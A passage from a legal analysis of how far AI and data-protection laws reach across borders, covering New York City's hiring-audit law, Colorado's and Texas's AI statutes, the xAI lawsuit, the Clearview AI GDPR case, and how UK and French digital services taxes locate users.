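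It is harder to tell whether the law covers a remote job. Suppose a woman in Queens applies for a fully remote job at a company with offices in New York and Austin. Her manager would be in Austin, but the team meets in New York twice a year. At the roundtable, officials said the law would apply if the company's only office were in New York and would not apply if it had no office there. For companies with offices in both places, Seyfarth suggests considering how often the employee will work in the New York office, which location the work is for, and which office, if any, the employee will have to visit. These factors conflict in her case. Crowell & Moring's *NYC Releases FAQs on Automated Employment Decision Law* (2023) points out that the FAQ, released the following month, does not explain how to tell whether a remote job is "associated with" a city office.

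The company could probably influence the answer by advertising the post as "Austin (remote)", and an applicant would have little means of challenging that label. Oddly, the rule also means that the law does not apply to a job done entirely from an apartment in Queens if the employer has no office in New York.

The last applicant lives in Houston and wants a job there, but a Manhattan employment agency screens the applications. The agency needs a bias audit even though neither the applicant nor the job has any link to New York, but it does not have to notify the applicant. The FAQ does not explain which office counts as the location of an agency with offices in several cities.

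### Few audits, and little evidence about location

A Cornell University study checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted bias audits and 13 had posted notices. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* reports that the researchers thought the numbers were low partly because employers can decide whether the law covers them. Some employers said their tools did not meet the law's definition, and many lacked data on applicants' race and gender.

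Gerchick et al. (2025) tried to collect every audit that was public by early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, and found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500. Neither study measures the rate of compliance, because an outside researcher usually cannot tell why an employer has no posted audit. The employer may be breaking the law, but it may also use no such tool, have no jobs in the city, or give its tool too little weight to meet the law's definition.

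The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, had better access. In a December 2025 audit, the Comptroller examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, the city had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The staff also made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and operators misdirected 75% of them. The city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

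Doubt about the law's scope contributed to the low numbers, but the doubt researchers documented was about which tools the law covers. Employers who were unsure whether a job was in the city do not appear in the Cornell findings that PYMNTS reports or the Comptroller's findings that DLA Piper summarises. Their absence is weak evidence that location caused no trouble, because an employer that wrongly treated a remote job as an Austin job would post nothing. Complaints are also unlikely to expose the mistake, because the city asks complainants to name the tool and its type, which an applicant who received no notice will seldom know.

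### Texas, South Korea and Colorado

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, covers anyone who does business in Texas, develops or deploys an AI system there, or produces a product or service that Texas residents use. A chatbot company in Lagos with a few subscribers in Dallas meets the last condition, even if it never sought customers there. But that condition depends on where users live, and a person affected by an AI system often isn't a user. If a bank in Oklahoma buys credit scores from a company in Lagos to assess a borrower in Dallas, the user is the bank, not the borrower. The Act's broad scope also matters less because the Act mainly prohibits building or deploying AI for certain harmful purposes and imposes few routine duties on private companies.

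South Korea's AI Basic Act also took effect in January 2026. It applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. This is the effects approach of the Intel case, without the stated requirement that the effect be foreseeable, immediate and substantial. The Act defines affected persons separately from users, and its scope clause mentions only users. Someone in Seoul rejected by a foreign lender would therefore probably have to rely on an effect on the Korean market. The Act also requires some large foreign AI companies to appoint a representative in Korea, which gives the regulator someone it can reach, much as product law does with importers.

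Colorado protects its residents and people who seek opportunities in the state. Governor Jared Polis signed a law on 14 May 2026 to replace the state's earlier AI Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The new law's duties begin on 1 January 2027, unless litigation delays them. The law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers automated tools that "materially influence" decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. To materially influence a decision, a tool's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people.

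Deployers must tell consumers that they use such a tool. Within thirty days of an adverse decision, they must also explain the part the tool played and how to request more information, including the developer's name. If a similar rule had applied in the loan example, the woman in Lyon could have found out about the company in Lagos.

Colorado's law defines a consumer as a Colorado resident, expressly including resident job applicants, or "any individual whose access to, eligibility for, or opportunity in Colorado is evaluated" by a person doing business in the state. Developers and deployers have duties only if they do business in Colorado, a phrase the definitions do not explain. The law's housing protections cover only homes in Colorado, so they apply to a Kansan renting an apartment in Denver but not to a Denver resident renting one in Kansas.

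The four job applicants fare quite differently under the two laws. For Colorado, the table uses Denver in place of New York and treats every employer and agency as doing business in the state.

| Applicant and job | New York City | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Lives outside the jurisdiction, job at an office inside it | Audit, but no notice | Notice |
| Lives inside, job in Boston | Neither | Notice |
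| Lives inside, remote job with no clear office | Depends on the associated office | Notice |
| Lives and would work in Texas, employment agency inside | Audit, but no notice | Probably no notice |

Colorado's approach largely avoids the problem of remote jobs because it covers applicants who live in the state, wherever the office is. But it requires employers to know where applicants live. An employer in Boston that does some business in Colorado would have to identify the Coloradans among its applicants or, more simply, post a prominent public notice for everyone, which the law allows.

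### The constitutional objection to reaching across state lines

The US Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts have inferred that this limits the states' own power over such commerce, a doctrine known as the dormant Commerce Clause. On 9 April 2026, xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, sued Colorado's attorney general over the earlier AI Act. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists six constitutional claims, most of which do not concern territory.

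In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), xAI objects that the Act protected Colorado residents even when the resident, the use of the system and the decision were all outside Colorado. It gives the example of a health care company that has no offices in Colorado and uses Grok under a contract with xAI, a Nevada company based in California. If a Colorado resident visits one of the health care company's clinics outside Colorado and Grok contributes to a medical decision there, xAI argues that it could be liable under Colorado law.

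A 2023 Supreme Court decision, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, makes this argument harder to win. The Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though most of the affected farmers were in other states. xAI accepts that under this decision a state law may have effects elsewhere, but it relies on a footnote that distinguishes laws directly controlling deals made in other states by people with "no connection to the State".

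Colorado could reply that xAI has a connection to the state. The company acknowledges in its complaint that it does business there, with individual and business customers and many registered Grok users. The Act also applied only to developers doing business in Colorado. xAI could answer that its customers in Denver have nothing to do with a decision at a clinic in Nevada. That is a reasonable point about fairness, but the footnote's wording is about the connections of the people involved, which favours Colorado.

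xAI's closest precedent is *Styczinski v. Arnold*, a 2022 decision in which a federal appeals court rejected a Minnesota law on dealers in precious metals. The law covered a sale anywhere in the world between a dealer and a Minnesota resident, so a dealer could break it "without conducting a single transaction in Minnesota". This is a residence test in nearly pure form. But the decision came before the pork case, does not bind courts in Colorado, and concerned a law that could reach dealers with no business in the state.

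Another Minnesota case more closely resembles the AI supply chain. A state law banned excessive price increases on generic drugs sold or delivered to consumers in Minnesota, and manufacturers objected that it regulated sales made wholly outside the state. Center of the American Experiment's *Federal judge halts Minnesota AG Ellison from enforcing new prescription drug price* reports that the judge blocked the law and found the challenge highly likely to succeed. An AI provider could likewise sell its system to a deployer in one state, and the deployer's decisions could affect residents of another. The comparison is imperfect because Minnesota was trying to control prices, while Colorado was regulating how AI systems affect its residents.

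xAI also argues that even if Colorado may regulate some conduct elsewhere, the burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefit. This is the test from *Pike v. Bruce Church*, a 1970 Supreme Court case. The company contends that it would have to alter Grok nationwide, and perhaps retrain it, although other laws already prohibit discrimination in the same fields.

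An AI company may be able to change its product in one state without changing it everywhere. Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*, reports that Grok had already changed in Minnesota before a judge refused, on 4 September, to suspend the state's law against AI tools that create fake nude images. Still, blocking a feature for users in one state is easier than correcting bias for its residents. An employer in Ohio that screens résumés with Grok may not tell xAI which applicants live in Colorado, and a company can't reduce a model's bias just by switching off a feature.

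The court paused the earlier Act on 27 April without deciding how far Colorado's authority extends. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), the court told xAI to file a new motion or, if necessary, an amended complaint within 28 days of final rules or a replacement law. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was still suspended in October and that the attorney general would hold a hearing on 26 October on rules for the new law. The US Justice Department has joined the lawsuit on xAI's side, but Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes the department's case as being about equal protection, not territory.

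xAI's clinic example is much weaker under the replacement law. A developer now has to supply documents only to deployers, which the law defines as persons doing business in Colorado. If the health care company does no business there, xAI doesn't have to supply it with any documents under that provision. Colorado would have more trouble defending the requirement that a Boston employer give notice to a Denver resident who applies for a job in Boston. Protecting non-residents who apply for jobs in Colorado is easier to defend, because the state has an evident interest in how employers fill those jobs.

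This objection may be stronger against Texas's law than Colorado's, because a company can fall under the Texas law by producing something that residents use, without otherwise doing business in the state. The objection is much weaker against New York City's Local Law 144. An applicant's place of residence never brings an employer under that law, and even in the Houston example, the agency that has to obtain the audit is in Manhattan.

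## Clearview AI: people in one country, users in another

UK data protection law can bind a company that has no office or customers in the UK if it handles data about people there. In May 2022 the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, used that rule to fine the American facial recognition company Clearview AI about £7.5 million. Clearview sold searches of its database to police and security agencies in other countries. The dispute, which has reached the Court of Appeal, is about whether UK law applies when some of the people in the photographs are in the UK but everyone who reads and acts on the search results is abroad.

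### How a search works

According to the Upper Tribunal's *ICO v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), Clearview's programs visit public web pages and copy the pictures they find, along with the page address, any caption and, on social media, a link to the profile. Software discards pictures without faces, turns each face in the rest into a vector (a long list of numbers), and stores similar faces close together.

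A client uploads a photograph, and the system compares the face in it with the whole database. It returns up to 120 pictures in order of similarity, with a green circle for a very close likeness and an amber one for a weaker one. The client, not the system, decides whether two pictures show the same person, and can open the original web page to learn more.

The database held over 20 billion images in October 2022 and was growing by an estimated 75 million a day. Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026) puts it at more than 60 billion. Clearview estimated in January 2022 that only 2% of the images still carried location data from the camera, because social media sites usually remove it when people upload photographs.

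Clearview let a small number of UK clients try the service between June 2019 and March 2020, and they made 721 searches. When the regulator acted, the company's clients were in the United States and in countries such as Panama, Brazil, Mexico and the Dominican Republic.

### Article 3(2) of the GDPR

The case involves two nearly identical laws, the EU's GDPR for what Clearview did before 2021 and the UK's own version for what it did afterwards. Article 3(2) extends both to businesses with no establishment in the territory. It applies if they process the personal data of people who are there and if the processing is "related to" one of two activities:

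- (a) offering goods or services to people in the territory, whether or not they pay
- (b) monitoring people's behaviour, as far as that behaviour takes place in the territory

Point (a) is a targeting rule, much like the one in the Austrian hotel case. Point (b) does not expressly require intention. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, infers a weaker requirement from the word "monitoring". In guidelines that the Upper Tribunal quotes at length, the Board reasons that a company must have a specific purpose for collecting and reusing data about people's behaviour, so handling data about someone in the EU is not enough by itself. The Board's examples of monitoring include CCTV, tracking by cookies and health apps that report on their users.

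Article 3(2) applies regardless of a person's citizenship or residence. The Board reads it as requiring the person to be in the territory when the monitoring happens, so it covers a Texan on holiday in London but not a Londoner on holiday in Texas. This test is hard to apply to stored photographs. Someone might take a picture in London in 2015, Clearview might copy it in 2022, and a detective might find it in 2026, when the person in it lives in Sydney. The judges did not have to choose among those dates, because a database of this size almost certainly includes people who were in the UK on all of them.

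### The fine and the first appeal

The regulator issued two notices on 18 May 2022. One imposed a penalty of £7,552,800. The other, according to Ashfords, required Clearview to stop obtaining and using the personal data of UK residents and to delete what it held. Clearview appealed both notices to the First-tier Tribunal, which considered jurisdiction first.

In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal agreed with the regulator on territorial scope. It reasoned that a description of behaviour needs a verb, so a person's height or name does not count, but where they are, what they are doing and whom they are with do. Police who used search results to find out such things were monitoring the people in the pictures. The tribunal thought Clearview itself was not monitoring anyone, because turning faces into numbers is a mathematical exercise that reveals nothing about behaviour. But the police could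 not have monitored people this way without the database, so Clearview's work was "related to" the monitoring. 5 Essex's *The Data Brief* quotes the tribunal's finding that the processing could affect UK residents "even though it is not used by UK customers".

Clearview still won. The GDPR does not apply to activities "outside the scope of Union law", and the tribunal held that work for foreign governments was such an activity, so it set the notices aside.

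### Monitoring without a watcher

The regulator appealed to the Upper Tribunal, which Clearview called "completely unprincipled", according to Biometric Update's *UK tribunal reinstates fine against Clearview AI, clarifies GDPR scope*. In October 2025 three judges allowed the appeal. It succeeded on three of four grounds, according to the ICO's statement *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The failed ground concerned the trial with UK clients, which the regulator's lawyers had not pursued in their submissions to the lower tribunal.

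The Upper Tribunal went further than the lower tribunal and held that Clearview itself monitors people. Clearview had argued that monitoring means watching, and that nobody at the company can see the data. The tribunal replied that a hotel that leaves a camera recording in its lobby monitors its guests even if no one ever plays the tape, because the hotel records them so that someone can look at the tape if the need arises.

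Clearview also pointed out that it files pictures by face, not by behaviour. The judges thought this helped the regulator's case, since anyone who wants to follow people's behaviour will file the material by person. They described what the system held on one man before any client had asked about him, which included pictures of him smoking, drinking, performing music, holding a large quantity of dollar bills and carrying a handgun, as well as police mugshots and photographs taken over time with the same child.

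Clearview's better argument came from *Soriano*, an earlier case about a US website's articles on a man in England. In that case, the Court of Appeal suggested that merely compiling information about someone's behaviour might not amount to monitoring. The Upper Tribunal largely accepted this, but said that Clearview also analyses and sorts the data, and stores it so that clients can profile people later. Under the tribunal's definition, automated collection, sorting and storage count as monitoring if the company does them with a view to later profiling, including by someone else.

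What this definition covers depends mostly on its element of purpose. A web archive also copies billions of photographs, but it probably falls outside the definition because it does not arrange them by person so that clients can investigate someone. A company that scrapes text to train a language model is probably outside it too, since it collects a great deal about what people do but usually doesn't build a file on each of them. The definition would probably cover a company that scraped professional profiles to score job candidates.

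### Processing "related to" someone else's monitoring

The judges also gave an alternative reason in case they were wrong about Clearview's own monitoring. They agreed with the First-tier Tribunal that point (b) applies to a company that does no monitoring itself if its processing is related to monitoring by someone else.

Clearview argued for a narrower reading of Article 3(2). The words "related to" introduce both of its points, and Clearview said that because point (a) covers only those who offer goods or services, point (b) should cover only those who monitor. The tribunal saw no inconsistency in giving "related to" its ordinary meaning, a connection between two things, and letting each point define those things. It also noted that legislators could have left out "related to" if they had wanted the narrower rule. The European Data Protection Board gives the example of an American health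 app that monitors users in the EU and stores their data with an American cloud company. The Board treats the cloud company as covered too, although it only provides storage.

That example supports the regulator less than it seems to. The cloud company is a processor, which handles data on another company's instructions, while Clearview is a controller because it decides for itself what to collect and why. The Upper Tribunal acknowledged that the facts differ but thought the principle still applied. Clearview's counsel conceded that on an ordinary reading of the words the company would be in "grave difficulty". She relied instead on a principle that courts should give laws the least foreign reach their words allow, out of respect for other states. The tribunal declined to apply that principle to a provision that legislators had expressly written to apply abroad.

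The judges also did not accept that a foreign supplier cannot know what its clients do. Clearview might not know what a client did with a given result, but it marketed the service, in materials titled "Lunch and Learn", as a way to learn about people as well as to identify them, and a supplier will have trouble denying that it foresaw a use it advertised.

### Proof that British people were affected

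Nobody produced an example of a search in which a foreign police force had found a person in the UK, so Clearview argued that the regulator had no evidence of monitoring there. The courts instead reasoned that it was "inevitable" that a database of billions of faces included people in the UK. Each search compares the uploaded face with the whole database, so every search also processed the vectors of those people's faces.

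The last step, showing that people in the UK had been monitored, was less certain. The First-tier Tribunal thought British people were less likely to appear in the results, since police in Brazil mostly investigate crime in Brazil. But it found that some monitoring of people in the UK had more likely than not taken place, because some crime is international. The Upper Tribunal held that the First-tier Tribunal was entitled to make that finding. It added that Article 3(2) has no minimum threshold, and that the small scale of any monitoring in the UK matters only when deciding whether to impose a penalty and how large it should be.

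This makes proof much easier for a regulator than a rule that required tracing a particular output, but the method works only for large datasets. Clearview's database is so large that nobody needs to identify a single British face in it to show that it contains some. A lender with 500 applicants may have none in the UK, so a regulator would have to check the files.

### Clients that are foreign states

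Both sides agreed that the GDPR does not regulate foreign governments. Clearview argued that when a Brazilian detective uploads a photograph, the detective's work and Clearview's merge into one act, so regulating the company interferes with Brazil "through the back door". Clearview did not claim to be a foreign government or to act as an agent of one.

The Upper Tribunal found that the detective chooses the photograph and Clearview then searches the database, with neither taking part in the other's task. The judges compared this to any other transaction in which two parties exchange data. They also read the exemption for matters outside EU law more narrowly than the First-tier Tribunal had. In their view, the exemption only divides responsibility between the EU and its member states, so it does not concern foreign states or their suppliers.

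Some of Clearview's clients were private contractors. A party that challenges a penalty has the burden of proof, and Clearview had not shown that those contractors exercised a state's own authority. Privacy International, a charity, intervened in the case on the regulator's side. Its *Clearview and the long arm of the law* warns that any other result could leave a gap in which neither the state nor its supplier is accountable to anyone. The warning has some force, but the gap would exist only from the British point of view, because Brazil can still regulate its own police and the United States can regulate Clearview.

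### The Court of Appeal

Clearview received permission to appeal on 19 December 2025. The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026 but had not given judgment by early December. Crane (2026), in *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal*, expects the ruling to interest many data protection lawyers because it concerns the territorial scope of both the EU and the UK law.

Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, sets out the three grounds from Privacy International's written argument. Clearview's own was not among the documents published with it, so this is an opponent's account:

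1. Clearview does not itself monitor people in the UK.
2. Its processing does not relate to its clients' monitoring in the sense of Article 3(2).
3. Even if it does, the processing is exempt because it forms part of a service to foreign states.

Privacy International supports the regulator on the first two grounds. It replies that the third cannot help Clearview if the first fails, because the company claims no immunity for monitoring that it does itself. The definition of monitoring may therefore decide the case. Clearview has a respectable argument on that definition, since the First-tier Tribunal found it more natural to say that the police do the monitoring. The second ground looks harder for the company because its counsel made a concession about the ordinary meaning of the words.

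*Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports a more practical argument, that an order to delete data could end Clearview's business. If only about one image in fifty carries location data, the company can't easily delete only the British ones. It tried something similar for Illinois after a settlement there in May 2022. It blocked photographs with Illinois location data and stopped creating vectors from images on servers with Illinois internet addresses, or on websites with words such as "Chicago" in their URLs. A British version would miss a picture taken in Leeds and posted without location data on an American social network, and it would remove an American's holiday photographs of London.

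After more than four years, no tribunal has ruled on whether Clearview broke the law or whether the fine was justified. If Clearview loses, the case goes back to a new First-tier panel, which will decide both questions.

### Where a rule based on use would place the search

Suppose a detective in Panama City uploads a photograph, Clearview returns a picture of a man in Leeds, and the detective uses the result to open an investigation in Panama. On the Upper Tribunal's reading, UK law governs Clearview's part in this because of where the man is and what the pictures show him doing there. Under a rule based on where the output was used, the relevant place would be Panama. The EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that build face databases by untargeted scraping since February 2025. But if the man were in Lyon instead, a ban that reached Clearview only through output "used in the Union" would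 seem not to cover this search.

In *Google v CNIL* (2019), the CJEU let the searcher's location limit a data protection right. The French regulator wanted Google to remove links about a person from its search results worldwide. The court accepted that a search made outside the EU can have immediate and substantial effects on someone inside it, and that EU legislators could have required worldwide removal. But it held that they had not, so Google could comply by hiding the links from people who searched inside the EU.

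Clearview relied on that judgment, but the Upper Tribunal distinguished it. Google had an establishment in France, so nobody disputed that the law applied to it, and the case was about how much one right required. The distinction is sound, but the result is odd. A woman in Lyon cannot use EU law to make Google hide an old newspaper story from readers in Panama, but she may be able to object when Clearview shows her face to the Panamanian police.

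Article 3(2) also helps with a version of the loan example that was difficult under the AI Act, in which the bank is in London and the applicant is in Lyon. If the bank advertises loans in France, it offers services there, and the GDPR also applies to the Lagos company if it scores applicants on the bank's instructions. If the applicant approached the bank on her own initiative, point (a) probably fails. Point (b) might still apply if the model uses her card payments in Lyon, which record where she goes and what she buys. Point (b) would be hard to apply if the model used only her salary and the size of the loan. British tribunals do not bind EU courts, and the CJEU has not yet decided a similar case under point (b).

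### Fines that regulators cannot collect

Clearview told the Upper Tribunal that asserting authority over foreigners with no presence in the UK is usually futile as well as objectionable. The judges did not treat futility as a reason to read the law narrowly. However, Clearview's claim of futility has held up well in Europe when it comes to collecting fines.

| Regulator | Announced | Amount |
|---|---|---|
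| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million |
| France | May 2023 | €5.2 million for failing to show compliance with the 2022 order |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million, and up to €5.1 million more for continued breaches |

These come to €95.7 million before the additional Dutch penalties. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers, and said that EU authorities had found no way to enforce their fines and bans. The Commissioner cannot recover the British penalty while an appeal is pending, so Clearview does not yet have to pay it.

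Regulators would normally pursue a debtor where it keeps its money, which for Clearview means the United States. American courts follow an old rule against enforcing foreign punishments. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in *The Antelope* (1825) that "the Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another". In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), the Supreme Court held that a law is penal in this sense if its purpose is to punish a wrong against the public rather than to compensate the person harmed. A data protection fine goes to the state and is meant to punish and deter, so it is penal. Most American states also have statutes for recognising foreign money judgments, but these exclude fines and taxes.

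The rule exists because a fine is an exercise of a government's power over its own territory. A New York judge who collected a fine for the French regulator would be using that power for France, often in support of policies that American legislators never adopted. English courts also refuse to collect other countries' fines. Governments can agree by treaty to collect each other's fines, but the GDPR cannot require an American court to cooperate.

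Compensation is easier to enforce abroad. If the man in Leeds won damages from Clearview in an English court, an American court could in principle enforce the award. It would first consider whether the English court had fair grounds for jurisdiction, and a business with no office or customers in England would have a strong defence. He could instead try suing in the United States, where Clearview is clearly present, but people there have also had difficulties. Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* reports that a federal appeals court threw out a settlement between Clearview and people who accused it of misusing their photographs, in part because the benefits were "meager".

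Noyb has taken another approach by filing a criminal complaint. A company can stay out of Europe indefinitely, but its managers may want to travel there, and a criminal court can act against them when they do. The Dutch regulator had already said it was investigating whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally responsible.

Authorities can also act against users in their own jurisdiction. Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor in 2021 for using Clearview without a legal basis. In the loan example, this would mean acting against the bank in Paris rather than the company in Lagos. European authorities can't do this for searches by police in Panama, because the user is outside Europe.

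### DeepSeek and control over access

European regulators had more evidence of local use in the case of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. The two companies behind it told Italy's data protection authority that they did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to them, but people in Italy were using the service. On 30 January 2025 the authority ordered the companies to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

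Berlin's data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek in May 2025 to withdraw its apps or stop unlawfully sending users' data to China. When it did neither, she reported the app to Apple and Google in June as illegal content, using the notice procedure in the EU's Digital Services Act. She argued that DeepSeek was subject to the GDPR because the app stores offered the app with a German description and people could use it in German. The CJEU looked for this kind of evidence of targeting in the hotel case.

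Her notice required Apple and Google to examine the complaint and reach a decision, but it did not order them to remove anything. A store that leaves up an app after learning that it is illegal risks liability itself. Both companies have subsidiaries, staff and revenue in the EU, so the commissioner could put pressure on them that DeepSeek could have ignored.

A blocking order works in a similar way but is compulsory. A court or authority directs internet providers in its territory to stop connecting customers to a site. The foreign company need not cooperate, because the providers carry out the order. People can still reach a blocked site through a virtual private network, which makes their connection appear to come from another country, and removing an app from a store does not delete it from phones. DeepSeek has also published several of its models for anyone to download and run on their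 own computers, and blocking its chatbot does not affect those copies.

These methods depend on having users in the territory. Blocking Clearview's website in the UK would affect almost no users, since its clients are elsewhere. The company's scraping software does reach the UK, and it is harder to stop. The First-tier Tribunal found that scrapers run by Clearview's contractors ignore the standard file that website owners use to ask such programs to stay away, but that a password would keep them out. To prevent Clearview from collecting British faces, website owners would have to put their photographs behind a login.

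### Appointed representatives

Article 27 of the GDPR requires most companies that fall under Article 3(2) to appoint a representative in the EU, and UK law has an equivalent rule. The representative is a contact for regulators and the public, keeps certain records and passes on orders. The company then has an address in the territory, but not necessarily any money there. The High Court in London held in *Rondon v LexisNexis Risk Solutions* (2021) that people cannot sue a representative for breaches by the company it represents. The European Data Protection Board likewise limits a representative's liability to its own duties.

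The EU's Digital Services Act gives the representative a bigger role by allowing authorities to hold it liable when the foreign company breaks that law. A professional representative who faces this risk has reason to ask for a deposit or insurance to cover a possible fine, or to turn down a client who seems likely to break the rules.

Either system works only if the company appoints a representative. When Italy fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, it also ordered the company to name a representative in the EU, but a company that ignores the fine can ignore the order too. The requirement is more effective against a business that wants to sell in the market, because an authority can make the appointment a condition of doing so.

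Under the AI Act, a provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative before it makes a high-risk system available on the EU market. If the Lagos company only sends scores to Paris and never supplies its model in the EU, this wording doesn't seem to require a representative, even though the Act may apply to the company because of those scores.

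## Digital services taxes: counting users by country

A digital services tax is a charge on what large internet companies earn from people in a country, whether or not the companies have an office there. The UK and France both have one. To work out what it owes each year, a company has to decide how much of its revenue came from people in the country, when it may know its millions of users only from an account, a payment or an internet connection.

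### Why the taxes locate users

Under international tax rules about a century old, a country can generally tax a foreign company's profits only to the extent that they come from physical activity there. The UK government's *Digital Services Tax Review Report* (2025) describes the result as a mismatch between where companies generate value and where they pay tax. An American social network, for example, can earn a great deal from British users while employing few people in Britain. France also concluded that physical presence no longer worked as a basis for dividing digital profits between countries. It introduced its own tax in 2019 after talks on an EU-wide tax failed, according to the law firm CMS. The British tax followed in April 2020.

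Basing the taxes on where companies are located would have defeated their purpose, because the complaint was that companies could serve a country from abroad. Users are much harder to move. Both taxes also fall on revenue instead of profit. A group can reduce its profit in a country by paying fees to a subsidiary abroad, but those fees do not change its revenue from users.

| | UK | France |
|---|---|---|
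| Services | Social media, search engines, online marketplaces | Marketplaces and other services that connect users, targeted advertising, sale of user data for such advertising |
| Rate | 2% | 3% |
| Worldwide revenue from these services | Over £500 million | Over €750 million |
| National revenue from these services | Over £25 million | Over €25 million |
| Where a user counts | Where the user normally is | Where the user's device is |
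| Receipts | £808 million in 2024–25 | €774 million expected for 2025 |

The French estimate comes from Bloomberg Tax's *Digital Tax Derided by Trump Is Backed by French Court* (2025). Britain confirmed its rate in the November 2025 review, and HMRC's *DST01200*, a page in the UK tax authority's manual, gives the same thresholds. On 27 October 2026, French deputies rejected two proposals to raise the rate to 15%. Supporters had expected about €4 billion a year in extra revenue, according to Musset's *Les géants du numérique ne seront pas davantage taxés* (2026). The National Assembly then rejected the whole revenue part of the 2027 budget, according to Musset's *Taxe au gigaoctet* (2026). The Senate passed its own version on 29 November, and a week of crucial negotiations was expected to follow, according to Public Sénat's *Budget : que contient la partie recettes adoptée par le Sénat ?*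 (2026). The French rate is therefore still 3%, but next year's budget is not settled.

### The UK: where a user normally is

*Digital services tax*, Part 2 of the UK's Finance Act 2020, defines a UK user as anyone "who it is reasonable to assume" is normally in the UK. A business user must instead be established there. Parliament did not define "normally". In *DST32000*, the tax authority HMRC explains that the word refers to where a person is most of the time, usually where they live, and not to where they are when they use the service.

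"Reasonable to assume" means more likely than not, judged on the information the company has. HMRC says the test should not make companies collect more information about users than their business already requires. In one of its examples, a woman who lives in the UK subscribes to a dating app while on holiday in Sodor, an invented country. She gives British contact and card details, so she is a UK user. On the same holiday she books a local journey through a transport app that holds no payment details, but its record of her regular trips in the UK is enough to treat her as a UK user.

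Companies can use delivery addresses, payment details, IP addresses, advertising contracts and the location of rented property, among other things. HMRC's *DST33000* deliberately does not rank them, and its examples show how the choice depends on what else is in the file:

- A customer orders wine to an address in Runcorn, with a billing address there, from an IP address in Lesotho. The customer is a UK user.
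- A man from Swindon books a flight while on business in Milan. His billing details outweigh his IP address, so he is a UK user.
- A spa booking site keeps no payment details and records only IP addresses. It can rely on them unless it has evidence to the contrary.

IP geolocation, which estimates a user's location from the internet address of the connection, is acceptable only when a company has no better evidence, such as a billing address.

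Under this approach, a person's location depends partly on who keeps the records. The woman on holiday would probably count as a user in Sodor for a company that saw only her IP address there. But a company cannot pick whichever answer suits it. In another example, a marketplace claims that a business in Sunderland is based in New Zealand, although everything in the marketplace's files indicates the UK, and HMRC rejects the claim.

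But this test gives a company that knows little no reason to find out more. That may not matter much at a tax rate of 2%, but it would matter more under an AI law, because a provider that kept no record of where its outputs went might escape the law altogether.

Once a company has located its users, it has to decide which revenue to attribute to them. Under the default rule in HMRC's *DST26000*, revenue is attributable to UK users if it arises in connection with them, which normally covers their subscription fees. Advertising revenue counts if a UK user sees the advertisement, even if a foreign business paid for it. When revenue involves both UK and other users, HMRC's *DST29000* requires the company to split it on a "just and reasonable" basis.

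The advertising rule distinguishes the customer who pays from the person who receives the content, as an AI law may also need to do. But the rule depends on someone viewing the content, so it would not cover the woman in Lyon, who never sees her credit score.

### France: a share of the worldwide total

France starts from the other end, with the worldwide revenue of each taxable service:

*tax = worldwide revenue × French share × 3%*

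The text that the Assemblée nationale adopted in 2019 places a user in France if the device they use is in France. Companies may establish the device's location by any means, including its IP address. The French tax administration also accepts geolocation data and a combination of consistent clues, such as the details in a customer account (DGFiP, *Taxe sur certains services fournis par les grandes entreprises du secteur numérique*, 2021). A user's usual home is relevant but not decisive on its own, and nationality is never relevant.

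The French share is not always a share of users. The DGFiP requires companies to keep different counts for different services:

| Service | What the company counts |
|---|---|
| Marketplace | Transactions in which the buyer or seller is in France |
| Other service connecting users | Accounts opened from France |
| Targeted advertising | Advertisements displayed to people in France |
| Sale of user data | Users whose data came, at least in part, from France |

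The last of these is the closest to the case of a person affected by an AI output. If a company sells data about a woman's browsing in Lyon, it counts her as a user in France because she was there when it collected the data. It does not matter where the buyer is, or whether she has since moved to Montréal. A law on AI outputs could likewise fix the person's location at one moment, such as the date of a loan application, so that later moves need not be tracked.

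The British and French rules are each reasonable, but together they count some people twice and miss others. If a Londoner visiting Paris sees an advertisement on her phone, Britain counts her because she normally lives in the UK, and France counts her because her phone is in France. A Parisian who sees one in London may count in neither country if the platform knows her home address.

To reduce double taxation of marketplaces, Britain halves its charge on the company's revenue from a transaction when a British user trades with someone who is normally in a country with a similar tax. AI laws have no equivalent relief for a provider whose output falls under two countries' rules.

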